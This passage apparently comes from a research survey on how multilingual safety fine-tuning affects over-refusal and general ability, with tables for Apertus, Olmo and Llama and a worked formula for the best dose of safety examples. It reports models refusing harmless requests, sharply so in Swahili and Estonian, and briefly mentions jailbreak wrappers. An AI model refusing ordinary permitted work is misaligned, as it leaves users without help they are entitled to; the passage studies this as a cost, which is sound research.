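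Standard capability tests did not reveal this over-refusal. As the number of safety examples rose from 0 to 2,000, the model's score went from 34.8% to 34.6% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 79.7% to 79.3% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. Both tests compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers, so it cannot refuse. On AlpacaEval, the model writes its own replies to general requests, few of which look harmful. An automated judge preferred its replies to a reference model's 30.2% of the time without safety examples and 33.0% with 2,000.

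Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the model over-refused partly because its training data contained too few examples like those in XSTest. If "kill" appears in the training data only in requests the model should refuse, the model can reduce its training loss by refusing whenever the word appears.

### The same training in other languages

Neuwinger and colleagues reused their templates to measure over-refusal in many languages. A template such as "How do I get into ___ without a key?" is harmful with "my neighbour's flat" in the blank and harmless with "my own car". They filled each template both ways and had a judge model sort the harmless versions. They counted a refusal as over-refusal only if a model could safely answer the prompt in full.

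The table gives the percentage of harmless HarmBench look-alikes that four instruction-tuned models refused before training, after SFT, and after SFT followed by DPO.

| Model | Language | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | English | 20.8 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| Apertus-8B | Other languages | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | English | 33.0 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
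| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Other languages | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | English | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Other languages | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Other languages | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |

SFT raised over-refusal in three of the four models, but only outside English. DPO then lowered it. Both Apertus models ended below their starting rates, and Llama ended close to its starting rate. Olmo still refused about seven times as many harmless requests outside English as before training.

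Olmo's over-refusal rose much more in some languages than it did on average. It went from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili and from 0.4% to 43.6% in Estonian. Judged by harmful compliance alone, Swahili would be one of the training's greatest successes, because its rate fell to 1.0% in the same run, tied for Olmo's lowest in any of the 59 languages.

One possible explanation is that Olmo separates harmful from harmless requests poorly in Swahili. With the same kind of cutoff on harmfulness scores as in the earlier calculation, letting through only 5% of harmful requests means stopping 57% of harmless ones at an AUC of 0.85, compared with 5% at an AUC of 0.99. Neuwinger and colleagues didn't measure how well Olmo separates the two, so this explanation remains a guess. Apertus refused few harmless requests in Amharic after the same kind of training, so low-resource languages don't always have this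 problem.

### How far to trust the rates

Human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels. When they disagreed, it was often because a softened or fictional version of a request still seemed harmful. If the other 35% are harmful, a model that correctly refused only those requests would still have an over-refusal rate of 35%. In the most favourable case, most of the Swahili refusals could therefore be correct. But the English and Swahili requests come from the same seeds, and Olmo refused only 10.1% of the English ones. Mislabelling is therefore unlikely to explain the 35-point gap between the two languages, unless it is much more common in the Swahili requests.

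For Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, most of the over-refusal after SFT disappeared when a second judge counted only full refusals. The models had mostly given partial or hedged replies, which are less of a nuisance than a flat refusal. This check did not cover Olmo. The two judges otherwise agreed much better on over-refusal (a kappa of 0.75 after reweighting the sample to match the full evaluation) than on harmful compliance.

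Even in English, different tests can show opposite trends. Llama's over-refusal on the English look-alikes fell slightly over the course of training, from 6.4% to 5.8%. On OR-Bench, a public set of prompts that seem harmful but are meant to be harmless, it rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that about 20% of OR-Bench is in fact harmful, so some of that rise may be an improvement. Apertus-8B's over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 82.6% to 34.6%.

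The results look somewhat worse with jailbreak wrappers. Across the languages tested, Apertus-8B refused 5.3% of harmless requests inside these wrappers before training and 8.5% after both stages. Olmo's rate rose from 10.0% to 21.3%. A developer might still accept these increases, because refusing a harmless request inside a jailbreak barely affects ordinary users.

### Matched harmless examples

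Adding harmless examples from the same templates to the training data makes it harder for a model to learn the wrong cue. If every training request containing "without a key" is refused, the model can fit the data by refusing whenever those words appear, but if half of those requests get a helpful answer, it has to consider what the user wants to get into.

Other accidental cues need the same treatment. In an earlier version of Neuwinger and colleagues' mixture, nearly all the short task requests in the safety data were paired with refusals, so a model could have learned to refuse short requests. To prevent this, the researchers added 25,103 short harmless requests. They also included 10,713 borderline requests, with answers that help the user but leave out dangerous details.

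The final SFT data had almost as many harmless examples as refusals, and the harmless examples had more weight in training (16.0%, compared with 10.5% for refusals). Harmless requests were even more prominent in DPO, where 91% of the pairs for Apertus-8B came from them. In each of these pairs, the preferred reply was a helpful answer and the rejected reply was a refusal. If the model hadn't refused on its own, the researchers instructed it to write a refusal, which let them make pairs from requests it already answered well. These pairs probably explain much of the fall in over-refusal after DPO, although the runs don't separate their effect from that of DPO itself.

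Olmo over-refused even though its training data had nearly equal numbers of harmless examples and refusals. Every run included harmless examples, so we can't tell how much higher the over-refusal rate would have been without them.

Matched examples may also do little to reduce refusals of harmless requests of a different kind. Neuwinger and colleagues trained the pretrained versions of both Apertus models on the safety data with and without general instructions, then tested them on 750 harmless cybersecurity prompts. The table gives the percentage refused.

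| Model | SFT with general instructions | SFT without them | SFT without them, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 4.6 | 38.7 | 2.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 5.2 | 66.6 | 4.1 |

Leaving out the general instructions made no such difference on the matched look-alikes. Apertus-8B refused 13.5% of the non-English ones with the instructions and 12.5% without them. A developer who tested only on look-alikes from the training templates would therefore have missed a serious problem with cybersecurity questions.

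*Who Bridges Safety?* instead kept over-refusal low by updating less than 1% of each model's parameters while training only on safety examples. After training, refusals on XSTest fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma-2-9B and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3-8B. XSTest is in English, so these rates don't measure over-refusal in Bengali or Swahili. The models also refused less than 1% of questions in a multilingual exam, but exam questions rarely look harmful.

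### The cost in general ability

Safety training can make a model less able as well as less willing to answer. The next table gives scores for Neuwinger and colleagues' instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | MMLU, before | MMLU, after SFT and DPO | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after SFT and DPO |
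|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.3 | 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 70.2 | 64.0 | 80.2 | 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 67.1 | 62.3 | 83.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0 | 63.6 | 84.0 | 68.5 |

The losses in mathematics are large, from 6.8 points in Olmo to 15.5 in Llama. Nearly all of them appeared during SFT, and DPO recovered little.

The refusals may not be the main cause of the drop in GSM8K scores. When the researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on the safety data alone, Olmo's score rose from 75.4 to 80.8 and Llama's barely changed. Apertus-v1.5 scored 67.6 before SFT, 66.8 after training on safety data alone, and 58.0 with the general instructions added. Apertus-8B, however, lost about 5 points with or without the general instructions. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the quality of the general instructions and the aggressive SFT caused the losses. The instruction-tuned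 models also had higher-quality training to begin with, so further training could set them back more.

Other training runs, including those of Bianchi and colleagues, who used LoRA, reduced general ability very little or not at all. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Llama's score on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, went from 40.7% to 40.9%, and its score on a multilingual version of MMLU went from 51.9% to 51.4%. So the training method and the rest of the training data seem to affect general ability more than the number of refusals does.

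### The useful dose

If over-refusal is still rising when harmful compliance levels off, the best number of safety examples may be below the saturation point. In language A from the earlier example, harmful compliance starts at 50% and falls toward a floor of 5%, with k = 200. Suppose over-refusal starts at 2% and rises by 3 points for every 100 safety examples. These numbers are invented.

| Safety examples | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Sum |
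|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 52.0 |
| 200 | 21.6 | 8.0 | 29.6 |
| 400 | 11.1 | 14.0 | 25.1 |
| 600 | 7.2 | 20.0 | 27.2 |
| 800 | 5.8 | 26.0 | 31.8 |

By one of the earlier criteria, this language reaches saturation at about 575 examples, where another 100 would lower harmful compliance by less than one percentage point. But the sum of the harmful compliance and over-refusal rates is lowest at about 400 examples. Going from 400 to 575 lowers harmful compliance by 3.6 points and raises over-refusal by more than 5.

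A plain sum treats a point of over-refusal as being as bad as a point of harmful compliance, and few developers would agree with that. If a point of harmful compliance is w times as bad, and each safety example adds s points of over-refusal, the useful dose is

n = k · ln( w · (b − f) / (k · s) ),

where b is the starting rate and f is the floor. With w = 1 and s = 0.03, this gives about 403 examples. With w = 5, it gives about 725, which is beyond the saturation point. A developer who is very worried about harm might reasonably accept more over-refusal for the last small reduction in harmful compliance.

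Languages can differ in s even when their harmful-compliance curves are identical. If over-refusal rose twice as fast in another language, the useful dose with w = 1 would be about 264 examples. At that dose the model would still answer 17% of harmful requests, but adding more refusal examples would make the overall result worse. If matched harmless examples halved the original rise in over-refusal without slowing the fall in harmful compliance, the useful dose would rise to about 542. Harmful compliance would then be 8.0% and over-refusal 10.1%, both lower than at the original optimum.

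None of the multilingual training runs described so far provides both curves over several doses in a language other than English. Suzuki and colleagues came closest, testing two doses in Japanese and finding no clear trend in the share of safe but useless replies. But they tested sensitive questions rather than harmless look-alikes, so a model could have begun refusing ordinary requests without affecting that share. Deng and colleagues tracked general usefulness at several doses, but they removed ordinary examples as they added safety ones.

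Neuwinger and colleagues measured harmful compliance and over-refusal in dozens of languages, but trained each model on only one amount of safety data. Olmo had a 45.1% over-refusal rate in Swahili after training on about 900 Swahili refusals. With 200, the rate might have been 10% or already 40%, and the useful number of Swahili examples would be very different in the two cases.
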